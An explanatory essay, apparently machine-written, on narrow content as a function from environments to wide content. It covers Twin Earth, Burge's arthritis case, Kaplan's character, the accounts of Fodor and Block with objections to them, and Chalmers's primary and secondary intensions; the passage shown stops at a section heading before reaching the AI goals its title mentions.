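# Narrow content as a function from environments to wide content, and AI goals specified in that form

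## What is narrow content, and why think of it as a function?

In the philosophy of mind, narrow content is the content a thought has solely because of its thinker's internal state. Wide content (also called broad content) is what a thought is about and the conditions under which it is true, both of which depend partly on the thinker's surroundings. Philosophers began to need the distinction in the 1970s, when a few thought experiments persuaded many of them that two people could be internally identical and still be thinking about different things. Philosophers still disagree about whether any content is narrow. Among those who think some is, one influential proposal is that narrow content is a function that takes an environment and returns the wide content the thought has there.

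### Content and truth conditions

The content of a belief, fear or wish is the way it represents some part of the world as being. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Narrow Mental Content* uses the example of the belief that water is a liquid at room temperature, which attributes a property to a substance under certain conditions. The belief is true if the substance has that property under those conditions, and false otherwise. A belief's truth condition is what the world has to be like for the belief to be true.

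Philosophers often make truth conditions precise using possible worlds, which are complete ways things could have been, including the way they actually are. In mathematics, a function pairs each input with exactly one output, as squaring pairs 3 with 9. A truth condition can therefore be treated as a function from worlds to truth values, called an intension. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Two-Dimensional Semantics* uses the example "Anand is a chess player". The intension of this sentence returns "true" for every world in which Anand, the fifteenth world chess champion, plays chess, and "false" for the rest. A function can exist without anyone calculating it, and may be just a very long table of inputs and outputs.

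### Twin Earth

Putnam (1975), in *The meaning of ‘meaning’*, attacked a pair of assumptions that he found throughout the traditional theory of meaning. One was that knowing the meaning of a word is just a matter of being in a certain psychological state. The other was that a word's meaning settles its extension, the set of things the word is true of. If both hold, two people in the same psychological state must be applying their words to the same things. Putnam meant "psychological state" in what he called the narrow sense, in which a state presupposes the existence of no individual except the person who is in it. (Being jealous of a neighbour doesn't qualify, since it requires a neighbour.)

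His counterexample is an imaginary planet, Twin Earth, which is almost exactly like Earth. The liquid that falls there as rain and fills the lakes looks and tastes like water and quenches thirst, and the English speakers of Twin Earth call it "water". But instead of being H2O, it has a long and complicated chemical formula that Putnam abbreviates to XYZ. In 1750, nobody on either planet knew the chemistry. Oscar lived on Earth then, and his counterpart on Twin Earth matched him in appearance, feelings, thoughts and interior monologue. When Oscar said "water" he was talking about H2O, while his twin was talking about XYZ. They were in the same psychological state, but the word had a different extension for each of them.

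On Putnam's account of how words like "water" get their extension, someone who points at a glass and says "this is water" means that a thing counts as water if it is the same liquid as this, and as most of what the community has been calling "water". Whether two liquids are the same is a theoretical question that may take a great deal of science to settle. The account therefore implies that the two men in 1750 did not both use the word for anything watery. An Earth speaker of 1750 who came across XYZ might well have called it water, but he would have been making a mistake that his successors could correct.

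The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out a flaw in this example. Human bodies consist largely of water, so a man on a planet without H2O can't be an exact duplicate of Oscar. Other examples from Putnam make the same point without this problem. In one, only an expert can tell aluminium pans from molybdenum ones, and on Twin Earth the two metals have swapped both names and abundance. Another uses elms and beeches, which Putnam admits he can't tell apart. He says that his concept of an elm is the same as his concept of a beech, yet "elm" refers to elms when he uses it, because he belongs to a community in which some people know the difference.

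Strictly, this concerns only words, but Colin McGinn and Tyler Burge soon extended it to thoughts. Oscar believes that water is wet. His twin has never encountered water or heard of it, so it is hard to see how he could have beliefs about it.

### Arthritis

*Individualism and the mental* (Burge, 1979) describes a patient with many ordinary beliefs about arthritis, such as that he has had it for years and that it hurts more in his wrists than in his ankles. He also believes that it has spread to his thigh. His doctor tells him that this is impossible because arthritis is an inflammation of the joints, and the patient accepts the correction.

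Next, Burge imagines the same man with the same physical history from birth up to the visit. He has the same pains, and hears and utters the same strings of sounds. The only difference is that the people around him use the word "arthritis" for various rheumatoid ailments, including ones outside the joints. Burge judges that in this second situation neither "arthritis" nor any other word the patient knows means arthritis. It is hard to see how he could have picked up the notion, so he probably has no beliefs about arthritis at all. His belief about his thigh is about some broader class of ailment, and it could easily be true. Burge concludes that the contents of the man's attitudes differ between the two situations because his social environment differs, although everything inside him is the same.

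Some philosophers reject these verdicts. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Internalism and Externalism in the Philosophy of Mind and Language* collects the main objections. Eddy Zemach doubted that pointing at a liquid in 1750 could have singled out H2O. Gabriel Segal and Tim Crane held that a man who thinks he can get arthritis in the thigh has a different concept from his doctor's, and has that same concept in both of Burge's situations. If they are right, ordinary content is already narrow and needs no special theory. The function proposal belongs to a middle position, which accepts Putnam's and Burge's examples but holds that thoughts also have narrow content.

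### The duplicate test

We can tell narrow content from wide by imagining exact duplicates of the thinker in other environments. A content of a thought is narrow if every duplicate must share it, and wide otherwise. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy contrasts a penny's shape with its being in someone's pocket, since a perfect copy must have the same shape but could be anywhere. By this test, being about H2O is a wide feature of Oscar's belief, and being about arthritis is a wide feature of the patient's.

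One reason to look for narrow content is that duplicates behave alike. Oscar and his twin, both thirsty, make the same movements towards the same sort of jug. If beliefs and desires cause behaviour through their contents, and if what a thing can cause depends only on its intrinsic properties, then the twins must share the contents that cause their behaviour. An astronaut who lifts a hundred kilograms on the Moon isn't stronger than someone who can't lift it on Earth. To compare their strength, one has to put them in the same place, and by that standard Oscar and his twin have the same powers. Burge replied that sciences often classify things by their normal surroundings. A heart and an organ for pumping waste are different kinds of organ, even if a surgeon could replace one with the other. That seems right, but it shows only that psychology *may* classify the twins differently, and we can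 still want to say what they have in common.

The other reason comes from a case of Saul Kripke's. Pierre grows up in France, hears about a fine city called "Londres", and believes what he would express as "Londres est jolie". Later he moves to an ugly part of London, learns English by immersion, and comes to believe what he would express as "London is not pretty". He never realises that Londres and London are the same city. Going by wide content, he believes of a single city both that it is pretty and that it isn't, which looks like a contradiction. Yet he has made no error in reasoning, and he could not discover the conflict by reflection alone. A natural explanation is that his two beliefs about London differ in narrow content.

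Lewis (1981), in *What Puzzling Pierre Does Not Believe*, took the case to refute a simple analysis of sentences about belief, and also objected that the analysis credits believers with a knowledge of essences that they don't have. The same objection could be made about Oscar, who has no idea that water is H2O. *Pierre and circumspection in belief-formation* reports that one popular response allows that people sometimes hold contradictory beliefs. Robert Stalnaker agreed that one must distinguish the world as Pierre takes it to be from the propositions that English sentences express, but denied that an accurate account of the former has to be narrow. His point has some force, because Pierre's case shows the need for something finer than wide content, but it takes a further argument to show that the finer thing lies wholly inside him. Still, the two cases fit together well if narrow content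 exists: the twins share a narrow content and differ in wide content, while Pierre has two narrow contents that happen to pick out the same city.

### The rule for "I"

Language already contains words that behave in the way this picture requires. "I" refers to Anand when Anand says it and to Serena Williams when she does, and yet nobody thinks the word is ambiguous. Kaplan (1977), in *Demonstratives*, explained this by distinguishing two kinds of meaning. The *content* of a sentence on a given occasion is what the speaker says with it. The *character* is the rule that settles the content from the occasion of use, and for "I" the rule is that the word refers to whoever is speaking or writing. Kaplan represents both as functions:

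- character takes a context of use and returns a content;
- content takes a possible circumstance and returns a truth value (or, for a single word, whatever the word applies to there).

An example adapted from the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses the sentence "I am a chess player" and three possible worlds that differ in which of Anand, his fellow player Boris Gelfand and Williams play chess.

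| Who says it | World 1: Anand and Gelfand play | World 2: Gelfand and Williams play | World 3: only Anand plays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anand | true | false | true |
| Gelfand | true | true | false |
| Williams | false | true | false |

Each row is a content. The character is the rule that takes a speaker and returns a row, and it is the same for all three speakers.

The two steps have to stay separate. Suppose someone says "I do not exist". The sentence is false whenever anyone utters it, but what the speaker says is true in any possible world where she was never born, including worlds with no speakers. So we first use the rule about speakers to pick out a person, and then check whether that person exists in each possible world, without applying the rule again.

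Kaplan also connects character with states of mind. He imagines identical twins, Castor and Pollux, whose upbringing and even brain states the experimenters keep in step. Each sincerely says "My brother was born before I was." One is right and the other wrong, so they believe different things, although they are in the same cognitive state and their beliefs have the same character. In another example, which Kaplan takes from the philosopher John Perry, two hikers each think "A bear is about to attack me." They think different things, but both curl up and keep still. If both instead believe that the bear is about to attack the first hiker, they believe the same thing, but the first curls up while the second runs for help. Behaviour here varies with character, and proponents of narrow content wanted it to vary with narrow content in the same way.

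### From "I" to "water"

Putnam himself made the comparison, writing that words like "water" have "an unnoticed indexical component", because water is whatever bears the right similarity to the water *around here*. He saw two ways to describe this. One could say that "water" has the same meaning on both planets but a different extension on each, as people normally say of "I", or that a difference in extension is automatically a difference in meaning. Putnam chose the second. In *World and Head*, McGinn says he thinks Putnam overstated his conclusion, because the examples show that content in Kaplan's sense is partly outside the head but do not show that character is.

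Applying the first option to thought gives the function proposal, which Stephen White and Jerry Fodor developed in the 1980s and Ned Block later called the mapping theory. Oscar and his twin share a rule, something like "the same liquid as the clear, drinkable stuff that fills the lakes where I picked up this concept". The rule returns H2O for Earth and XYZ for Twin Earth.

"Water" doesn't work quite like "I" or "here", though. If Oscar flies to Twin Earth, his word "here" refers to Twin Earth as soon as he lands. But his thoughts about water stay about H2O, at least for a good while, and he will mistake the local liquid for it. The function's input therefore has to include history. In what follows, a *context* is an environment together with whatever past dealings with it help settle what a thought is about.

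There is also no agreed rule for "water", whereas any competent speaker can state the rule for "I". The rule given above for "water" uses "liquid" and "lake", and the contents of those concepts may themselves be wide. *Why ‘Water’ is Nearly an Indexical* notes that Putnam eventually dismissed the suggestion that words like "water" are indexical. The paper defends a similar view, but only on the condition that "water" has a public linguistic meaning that serves as the rule. It denies that a speaker's private concept could serve as the rule, which is a difficulty for anyone who wants the rule to be in Oscar's head.

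Burge's arthritis case also shows that Kaplan's character is a model for narrow content, not the same thing. Characters come from linguistic convention, and Burge varies the conventions while keeping the patient the same, so the word "arthritis" has a different character in each of his two communities. A function that both versions of the patient share must take the community's usage as part of its input, perhaps along the lines of "the ailment that the people I got this word from call 'arthritis'".

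### What Oscar wants

All of this applies to desires and goals as well as beliefs. Just as a belief has truth conditions, a desire or goal has satisfaction conditions, which are the ways the world must be for it to be fulfilled. Kaplan's "I wish I were not speaking now" works like his other sentences. The context supplies a person and a moment, and the wish concerns worlds in which that person is silent at that moment, whether or not anyone else is speaking. According to *Must Psychology Be Individualistic*, Burge draws his conclusion for desires as well as beliefs, and McGinn argues in *A Puzzle about Desire (and Intention etc.)* that Pierre's predicament isn't specific to belief. Pierre might long to live in Londres while wanting above all to get out of London.

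Suppose that Oscar and his twin are both thirsty, and each says he wants water. If they just want something to quench their thirst, either liquid will do for either man. But if Oscar wants *water*, then on Putnam's account a glass of XYZ doesn't satisfy his desire, even if he drinks it happily and never finds out. His twin's desire feels the same, but only XYZ satisfies it. On the function proposal, the two men share a rule for what satisfies their desire, and the rule returns a different liquid for each. Whether they want the same thing depends on whether we mean the rule or the liquid. Anyone trying to give both men what they want would have to know which planet each came from.

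## How did Block and Fodor define the function, and does it count as content?

If Oscar and his twin share a rule that maps each environment to a liquid, a definition of that rule has to specify what it takes as input and what makes it the rule for this particular thought. Stephen White offered a definition in 1982, Ned Block discussed the function in 1986, and Jerry Fodor built an account of narrow content on it in 1987. Fodor held that narrow content *is* the function, whereas Block held that it is something in the thinker's head that *determines* the function. Some objections apply much more strongly to one of these views than to the other.

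### White's two contexts

Oscar's "here" refers to Twin Earth as soon as he lands there, but his "water" still refers to H2O. White's definition, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes it, can allow for this because it separates two contexts. The *context of acquisition* is the one in which a thinker acquired his concepts, and the *context of occurrence* is the one in which he has the thought. The *partial character* of a thought is a function that takes a context of acquisition and returns another function, which takes a context of occurrence and returns a wide content.

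The thought "There is water here" makes use of both steps:

| Where the thinker acquired "water" | What he thinks if he is now on Earth | What he thinks if he is now on Twin Earth |
|---|---|---|
| Earth | there is H2O at this spot on Earth | there is H2O at this spot on Twin Earth |
| Twin Earth | there is XYZ at this spot on Earth | there is XYZ at this spot on Twin Earth |

The table shows a small part of the partial character, and each row is one of the functions that the partial character returns. When Oscar steps out of his spaceship beside a lake and thinks "There is water here", his thought corresponds to the top right-hand cell and is false.

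A single step can do the same work, since a context already includes the thinker's history as well as his present surroundings. If *p* is White's partial character and *c* is a context, the one-step function *f* is

*f*(*c*) = *p*(*c*)(*c*).

The history in *c* settles which row applies, and the present surroundings in *c* settle which column. Fodor's function has this one-step form.

### Fodor's construction

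In *Psychosemantics* (1987), Fodor started from wide content and derived narrow content from it. Stich (2011) quotes the main steps in *Narrow Content Meets Fat Syntax*, first published in 1991.

Something about the way Fodor's twin is related to Twin Earth makes the twin's "water" thoughts be about XYZ. Fodor calls it condition C, whatever it is. He doesn't have to say whether it consists in drinking the stuff, in deferring to local chemists or in something else, because C is a placeholder for whatever the right theory of reference turns out to require. Some corresponding condition makes Fodor's own thoughts be about H2O. Such conditions *anchor* a thought to a particular part of the world. (Fodor had learned the term at Stanford, and said it was useful despite, or maybe because of, "not being very well defined".)

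Fodor relies on a counterfactual to explain narrow content. He and his twin are neurologically identical so, short of a miracle, if Fodor were in his twin's context, his "water" thoughts would be about XYZ if and only if his twin's are, and if the twin were in Fodor's context, the twin's "water" thoughts would be about H2O if and only if Fodor's are. Fodor warns against taking too literally the idea that narrow content is what remains of wide content once the anchors are removed.

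It follows that the same list of pairs goes with each man's thought: Earth with H2O, Twin Earth with XYZ, and so on through every other context. That list is a function from contexts to wide contents. Since a wide content fixes a truth condition, the function also leads from contexts to truth conditions, and Fodor uses this to say when two thoughts share a narrow content. They do so only if they give the same mapping from contexts to truth conditions. If N(*s*) and N(*t*) are the narrow contents of thoughts *s* and *t*, then

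N(*s*) = N(*t*) only if N(*s*)(*c*) = N(*t*)(*c*) for every context *c*.

Fodor states this as a necessary condition. If narrow contents are functions in the mathematical sense, the condition is also sufficient, because a function is just its set of ordered pairs.

Anyone who thinks that a person's inner state and context together determine what he is thinking about has to accept the counterfactual, since duplicates in the same context would share everything relevant. So if "context" covers everything outside the head that matters, every thought has a function of this kind. Fodor still needed to show that the function deserves to be called content and that psychologists could use it.

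The function also need not have a value for every context. Stich imagines a region where pots are made of molybdenum and people call that metal "aluminium". An expert there can tell the two metals apart by sight and touch. If an exact duplicate of this expert were in a region where the pots really are aluminium, the duplicate's beliefs would fit his surroundings so badly that they might not be about any metal, in which case the function would have no value for that context.

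### Block's two factors

Block (1986), in *Advertisement for a Semantics for Psychology*, divides meaning into two factors, one in the head and one that links what is in the head to the world. The factor in the head is *conceptual role*, the part that a representation plays in reasoning, in decisions and in the route from sensory input to behaviour. He compares it with the culinary role of herring, which includes only the causes and effects of herring that bear on human dining. Conceptual role likewise leaves out everything about a mental symbol that has no bearing on inference, decision and the like.

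Suppose someone's head contains the symbols "FELIX IS A CAT → FELIX IS AN ANIMAL". The arrow means "if ... then" if the formula interacts with others in the right way. Together with "FELIX IS A CAT", the formula tends to produce "FELIX IS AN ANIMAL", and together with "FELIX IS NOT AN ANIMAL", it tends to produce "FELIX IS NOT A CAT". All of these interactions happen inside the person, so exact duplicates share all their conceptual roles.

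Conceptual role doesn't settle what "water" refers to, since the same role goes with H2O here, XYZ on Twin Earth and some further liquid on "Triplet Earth". Block argues that it nevertheless settles *how* the word refers, and his example is the name "Moses". Saul Kripke asked his readers to suppose that Moses did nothing the Bible reports, and was an itinerant Egyptian fig merchant who spread stories about himself. If "Moses" meant "whoever did most of those things", the right response to the story would be that Moses never existed. In fact people respond that Moses existed and didn't do those things. They are treating the name as belonging to whoever stands at the far end of the right causal chain, whatever he did. Block's argument then runs as follows:

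- how people use a name in thinking about such cases is part of its conceptual role;
- this use makes one theory of reference true of the name and another false;
- the true theory, applied to a context, yields a referent;
- so conceptual role determines the function from contexts to referents.

Block adds that one can't infer the theory directly from people's reactions. Early in the debate over whether mental states are brain states, for example, many philosophers felt that something was semantically wrong with "I just drank a glass of H2O", probably because it mixes scientific and everyday language.

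The argument also applies to Burge's arthritis patient. His readiness to accept the doctor's correction is a fact about him and stays the same in both of Burge's situations, while what doctors mean by "arthritis" is part of the context. It is less clear that a person's inner dispositions always fix a single way of referring, and Block himself raised this difficulty against the mapping theory in 1991.

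Only a small part of the conceptual role fixes the function. When Oscar thinks something is pure water, he infers that it is colourless. But if he thought that pure water had a bluish tinge, he would still be referring to the same liquid. Block suggests, very tentatively, that the part that fixes the function may be the same for every natural-kind word. In that case the rule for "water" would contain almost nothing specific to water, and much less than a rule that mentions lakes and drinking. It would be something like "the kind of stuff that this word of mine is causally connected to in the right way", and the rule for "gold" would differ only in which word it was about.

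Fodor's and Block's accounts differ when applied to people who aren't duplicates. Suppose one neighbour believes that pure water is colourless and another believes that it is bluish, but in any given context both neighbours' "water" thoughts would be about the same liquid. By Fodor's criterion, their thoughts that water is wet have the same narrow content. Block uses "narrow content" for the whole role that helps to explain behaviour, so for him the neighbours' contents differ a little. He expects a science of the mind to replace "same or different" with degrees of similarity along many dimensions, although he thinks the part of the role that determines the function doesn't need degrees.

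Block also objects, in arguing against White, to defining narrow content by counterfactuals. Something that the twins share makes the counterfactuals about them true, and that shared thing seems a better candidate for narrow content than the counterfactuals themselves. Fodor stopped at the function because conceptual roles are hard to compare. If one person infers "dangerous" from "tiger" and another doesn't, it is unclear whether they have the same concept. Block says the crucial question for his theory is what counts as the same role, but he doesn't answer it. Fodor's criterion at least has a definite form, and it doesn't require two people to draw the same inferences.

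### Saying what the twins share

Fodor suspected that narrow content bothers people mainly because nobody can say what it is. He and his twin both say "Water is wet", but they don't both think that water is wet, because the twin has no thoughts about water, and they don't both think that XYZ is wet, because Fodor has none about XYZ. Any English sentence we used to report the shared content would have a wide content of its own. This is also a practical problem, because psychologists can't state laws about thoughts whose content they can't express.

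Fodor answered that we can "sneak up on" the shared content by mentioning a sentence instead of using it. We use the word "Paris" when we say that Paris is large, but only mention it when we say that "Paris" has five letters. So we can talk about the narrow content that goes with the English sentence "Water is wet" without saying which liquid a given thinker has in mind.

Stich, who opposed narrow content, thought Fodor's case here was stronger than Fodor had made it seem. He proposed a bracket notation in which a brain state has the narrow content *[water is wet]* if its wide content is that water is wet, or if it is the matching state in an exact duplicate of someone whose state has that wide content. The definition uses only wide content and the idea of a duplicate, so anyone who understands those can understand the brackets.

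Stich accepts that the notation has an odd consequence. Southern Sam knows that pots are typically made of aluminium, and knows little else about the metal. His duplicate, Northern Sam, lives where pots are made of molybdenum and people call it "aluminium". Each man's belief has two bracketed contents, *[pots are typically made of aluminium]* and *[pots are typically made of molybdenum]*. The northern expert's belief has only the second, because no duplicate of his could hold the corresponding belief about aluminium, except in a very strange story.

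Stich sees nothing surprising in this, but it shows that the brackets don't name Fodor's functions. A thought has exactly one function but can fall under several brackets, and the brackets group Northern Sam with an expert whose function may well be different. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports Curtis Brown's related objection that, under the definition, all thoughts with the same wide content have the same narrow content. Oscar's belief that water is wet therefore has the same narrow content as a chemist's. Pierre's two ways of thinking about London also have the same narrow content, although his case was one of the main reasons for wanting narrow content.

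Fodor's own method does better, provided that we say *whose* use of the sentence we mean. "The function that goes with Oscar's thought when he says 'Water is wet'" picks out one function, if Oscar's inner state fixes one. It describes the function without expressing it, just as we can state the rule for "I" without having another word that means the same. Inexpressibility therefore seems to me the least serious of the objections, although, inconveniently, nobody could ever write down more than a few of the function's pairs.

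### Truth conditions

Fodor and his twin each think "Lake Superior is full of water". If the lake is full of XYZ, the twin's thought is true and Fodor's is false, although the two thoughts share a narrow content. The function alone therefore doesn't determine whether a thought is true, even given all the facts about the lake. But a content was supposed to represent the world in a way that the world either matches or doesn't.

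Fodor largely conceded the point. He described his view as, in a sense, a "no content" account of narrow content, and he wrote that only wide contents have conditions of satisfaction. Stich noted that this is in tension with a test Fodor set in the same book, under which a psychological theory endorses beliefs and desires only if it postulates states that can be true or false, or satisfied or unsatisfied. Fodor tried to meet the test by saying that a narrow content is evaluable *relative to a context*. Stich doubted that it mattered much whether this was enough.

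Block had already faced a similar complaint from Fodor, who accused him of a "fallacy of subtraction". Fodor argued that taking the world away from meaning need not leave a kind of meaning, just as taking the colour away from redness doesn't leave colourless redness. Block replied that the dispute is merely verbal. He was willing to call narrow content a *determinant* of content, and he compared excluding it from semantics to excluding electrons from the study of matter because they aren't solid. But he thought that whatever fixes the route from context to reference has an especially good claim to be called "semantic".

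Block's reply is enough for anyone who only needs the function to be useful, but not for someone who wants narrow content to capture how the world seems to Oscar. A list of what he would be thinking about in various environments is not a view of the world. Later accounts start from the truth condition one can get from the function by asking, for each context, whether the thought would be true if that context were the thinker's own.

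### Causal powers

Fodor wanted the function for psychology. In *Content and Context*, Baker (1994) sets out Fodor's argument that psychology should classify mental states by narrow content. Its premises are that sciences classify things by their causal powers, that psychology classifies mental states by their content, and that a difference in wide content alone makes no relevant difference to causal powers.

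The comparison of the twins in a single environment was meant to establish the last premise, but by 1991 Fodor had seen a gap in it. Even in the same environment, one twin asks for water and the other for twin water, so their behaviour differs under those descriptions. He therefore added the condition that a difference between causes counts as a difference in causal power only if its connection with the difference in effects isn't a conceptual truth. If thinking about topology gives people headaches, that is an empirical fact. But it is true by the meanings of the words that thoughts about water lead to requests for water and not for twin water.

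Baker answers with an example about quiz shows. In one community, "jade" applies to two minerals, jadeite and nephrite, while in another the same-sounding word applies only to jadeite. Two duplicates, one from each community, appear on matching shows, and each has to identify a piece of nephrite. Both say "The stone is jade." The contestant from the first community wins the grand prize and retires, while the other goes back to a dreary job. Their beliefs differ in wide content, and no conceptual truth connects that difference with winning. But it is doubtful that the beliefs explain the result, because the local use of "jade" settles both what each contestant believes and which answer the judges accept. A contestant on the winner's show who had made the same sound as a pure guess would also have won.

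Besides his point that sciences classify organs by their normal surroundings, Burge argued that causes can act locally even if we classify them by their relations to distant things. He also held that psychology in practice already classifies them this way, citing David Marr's theory of vision, although Gabriel Segal and Frances Egan dispute his reading of Marr. *Must Psychology Be Individualistic* rejects Fodor's general claim about science but predicts that psychology will in practice classify duplicates together.

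A more modest argument of Block's holds up better against these replies. He imagines a tour bus filled with equal numbers of people from Earth and Twin Earth who don't differ in any relevant way in their genes or in the stimulation their bodies have received. The half from Earth prefer water to petrol, and the half from Twin Earth have no attitudes to water at all. A psychologist who counted this as a psychological difference would have to trace it to something that had affected nobody's proteins or synapses. That is a good reason to have *some* classification on which duplicates match, but it doesn't show that the classification should be by Fodor's function.

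### Too coarse or too fine

Stich proposed classifying brain states by their *fat syntax* instead. Two states have the same fat syntax if they have much the same causal relations to stimuli, behaviour and corresponding brain states. Duplicates share fat syntax as well as narrow content. Stich and Fodor both assumed that the mind is a kind of computer whose processes respond only to the form of its symbols. If the mind works this way, Stich argues, its laws will be about fat syntax, and narrow content will blur distinctions those laws depend on.

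Stich's main example is Helen Keller, who was deaf and blind. If a trusted informant told either of them that there was a fat cat in the room, they would believe it. Their beliefs would have the same wide content, and so the same bracketed content. But many sights and sounds that would give Stich this belief could never give it to Keller, so the fat syntax of the two states is very different. People who reason well and people who reason badly are further examples, since we ascribe the same beliefs to both.

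Kenneth Taylor rightly replied that the objection applies to the brackets, not to the function. Squaring and doubling both turn 2 into 4, but they are different functions because squaring turns 3 into 9 and doubling turns it into 6. Similarly, two thoughts can have the same wide content in the actual context and different wide contents in others. Perhaps Keller's thought and Stich's would differ in wide content in a place where the animals that look like cats are not the ones that feel like cats. The function also distinguishes Pierre's two concepts. Both refer to London in the actual context, but they would refer to different cities in a context where the "Londres" of his childhood was not the city he later moved to.

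Stich replied that it is unclear what it would mean to put him in Keller's context, and whether he would need her disabilities or her whole biography. He also argued that if Keller's thought differs from his in its function, the same may be true of people who differ from him much less, until only exact duplicates share any narrow contents. Psychology would then need a separate law for each person, which would make it useless.

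How far this slide goes depends on how much of a person's psychology affects the function. If Block's tentative suggestion is right, very little does, and most speakers will share their function for "water". But then the function leaves out most of what moves people to act, and Stich's original complaint applies again. A single classification seems unlikely to be both coarse enough for people to share and fine enough to explain what each of them does. Block avoids the problem by using the whole conceptual role to explain behaviour, and only the small part of it that fixes the function to explain how a word gets its reference.

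### Functions and algorithms

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that Fodor's account ignores differences in how a function is computed. A computer can multiply by repeated addition or by looking up the answer in a table, and both methods compute the same function. The encyclopedia also objects that the account allows too many functions. Any pairing of contexts with wide contents counts as a function, including one that returns H2O for Earth and the Eiffel Tower for any planet with an odd number of trees, but no human thought has a content like that. We care only about functions that a mind could somehow implement, which suggests that the algorithm is what matters.

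Fodor could reply that this confuses two levels of description. Two people may have the same content but process it differently, and that difference belongs in a computational theory of their minds. The objection is closer to a refinement of Block's view, because he already identifies narrow content with what underlies the function.

Still, "algorithm" is slightly misleading here, because an algorithm works on an input it is given, and nothing gives Oscar's brain the chemistry of the local lakes. A compass is a better comparison. The way its needle is built determines which way it will point at each place on Earth, so it fixes a function from places to directions, but the needle doesn't calculate the direction from a description of the place. Oscar's inner state could fix a function from contexts to liquids in the same way, with his environment determining which liquid he is thinking about.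 The objection does show that a list of pairs doesn't identify what in Oscar makes it his list.

### Fodor's change of mind

Fodor gave up narrow content in *The Elm and the Expert* (1994). By then he held that a mental symbol's content consists in its causal or lawlike relations to things in the world. This left him with a puzzle, which *Fodor's New Theory of Content and Computation* (Brook and Stainton 1997) reconstructs. If computation responds only to the form of symbols, and content depends on the outside world, why do the two correspond?

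He answered that they need to do so only reliably, in the actual world and in others with similar laws. Looking like a dollar bill doesn't guarantee being one, but things that look like dollar bills usually are, because the police stamp out counterfeiting. Twin cases would be a serious problem only if they happened often. Brook and Stainton report Fodor as saying that they don't occur here or in nearby possible worlds, and remark that in that case he needs no equivalent of the police to prevent them. In a more guarded passage, Fodor allows that they do sometimes happen, as the story of jade suggests, but dismisses them as accidents. He now thought that a psychology of wide content loses nothing important if it leaves out what such twins have in common.

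This claim is about what psychology can safely ignore. It gives no reason to think the function doesn't exist, or would be useless to someone who had to deal with unusual environments. Brook and Stainton also complain that Fodor understates the appeal of narrow content, since our thoughts seem to stay the same whatever causal environment we are in.

Aydede (1997), in *Pure Informational Semantics and the Narrow/Broad Dichotomy*, argues that Fodor hadn't really left the function behind. On the new theory, a mental symbol expresses a property under three conditions:

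- instances of the property cause the symbol in a lawlike way;
- any other lawlike cause of the symbol depends on that connection, and not the other way round;
- some things without the property do actually cause the symbol.

The first two conditions depend on what *would* cause the symbol, whether or not it ever has. Fodor used this to explain thoughts about unicorns, which have never caused anything. But dispositions to use a symbol in various circumstances are mostly in the head, so duplicates share them. Oscar and his twin would each respond to either liquid, so the theory seems to give both of them thoughts about *H2O or XYZ*.

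Fodor tried to avoid this result. He replied that the laws of nature rule out XYZ, but that doesn't help with twins on Earth. Aydede imagines two tribes in separate parts of a forest who lack modern chemistry, can't reach each other, and live with two different liquids that they couldn't tell apart. Fodor also replied that only causes a person could *really* meet should count, not those merely consistent with the laws of nature. But nobody can really meet a unicorn, so this reply undermines his account of thoughts about unicorns.

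Aydede concludes that the wide content of Fodor's later theory is extensionally equivalent to his old narrow content. The two classify thoughts in the same way because both depend on which stuff a symbol would be paired with in each context. He suggests that this may be a welcome result, since it could account for both what the twins share and how they differ.

The equivalence holds only if we keep track of which liquid goes with which context, and "H2O or XYZ" lists the function's outputs without that pairing. On the mapping theory, Oscar is mistaken when he lands on Twin Earth and calls the liquid in the lake "water", but he is right if his thought is about H2O *or* XYZ.

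## How do Chalmers and Jackson turn the function into a kind of truth condition?

David Chalmers and Frank Jackson each base an account of narrow content on a truth condition that covers every context Oscar might be in. Both use two-dimensional semantics, a framework that uses possible worlds both to determine what a thought is about and to determine whether it is true.

### Oscar's beaker

Oscar looks at a beaker of clear liquid and thinks "That beaker contains water." The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out three contexts he might be in. (Earth and Twin Earth are here two ways that a single planet might have turned out, not two planets.)

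- In context 1, Oscar acquired his concept of water from XYZ, and the beaker contains XYZ.
- In context 2, he acquired the concept from H2O, and the beaker contains H2O.
- In context 3, he acquired the concept from H2O, but the beaker contains sulphuric acid.

Each context belongs to a possible world, so there are three worlds as well. The context fixes which liquid the thought is about, and we can then check in each world whether the beaker contains that liquid.

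| Context that fixes what the thought is about | World 1: XYZ in the beaker | World 2: H2O in the beaker | World 3: acid in the beaker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Context 1 (concept from XYZ) | **true** | false | false |
| Context 2 (concept from H2O) | false | **true** | false |
| Context 3 (concept from H2O) | false | true | **false** |

Each row gives the wide content of Oscar's thought in one context. In context 1 he thinks that the beaker contains XYZ, which is true only in world 1. Rows 2 and 3 are the same because his concept is about H2O in both contexts, whatever the beaker contains. With a row for every possible context, the table would give Fodor's function in full.

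The cells in bold form the diagonal. Each shows whether the thought Oscar has in a given context is true in the world of that context. Robert Stalnaker called this a *diagonal proposition*, and here it is roughly "that beaker contains the stuff I got my concept of water from". In 1750 Oscar can't tell which row is his, so in one sense he doesn't know which wide content his thought has, but he can work out the diagonal without knowing any chemistry.

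### Centred worlds

In Putnam's story the two planets exist side by side rather than as alternatives. A complete description of that universe would mention both liquids, but Oscar couldn't tell from it which planet he was on. A context therefore has to include the thinker's position. Philosophers represent such a context with a *centred world*, which is a possible world together with a marked individual and time. W. V. Quine introduced the idea with a marked point in space and time, and David Lewis gave it its present form. Since the marked individual has a past, a centred world also includes the history that helps to determine what a concept is about.

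Chalmers (1995), in *The Components of Content (1995 version)*, gives the general definitions. Let *F*(*c*, *w*) be the truth value of a thought in world *w* if the centred world *c* turns out to be the thinker's own. (For a single concept, *F* returns a referent.) Write *c*′ for *c* without its centre, and *a* for the centred world that the thinker actually occupies. The thought then has two intensions:

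- its *primary intension* is the function *P*(*c*) = *F*(*c*, *c*′);
- its *secondary intension* is the function *S*(*w*) = *F*(*a*, *w*).

The primary intension is the diagonal, and the secondary intension is the row for the thinker's actual context, *a*. They share the cell *F*(*a*, *a*′), so they give the thought the same truth value in the actual world. Finding the secondary intension requires knowing about *a*, which may take a great deal of science. Chalmers later preferred the names *epistemic* and *subjunctive* intension, while Jackson calls them A-intensions ("A" for "actual") and C-intensions ("C" for "counterfactual").

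### If it is, and if it had been

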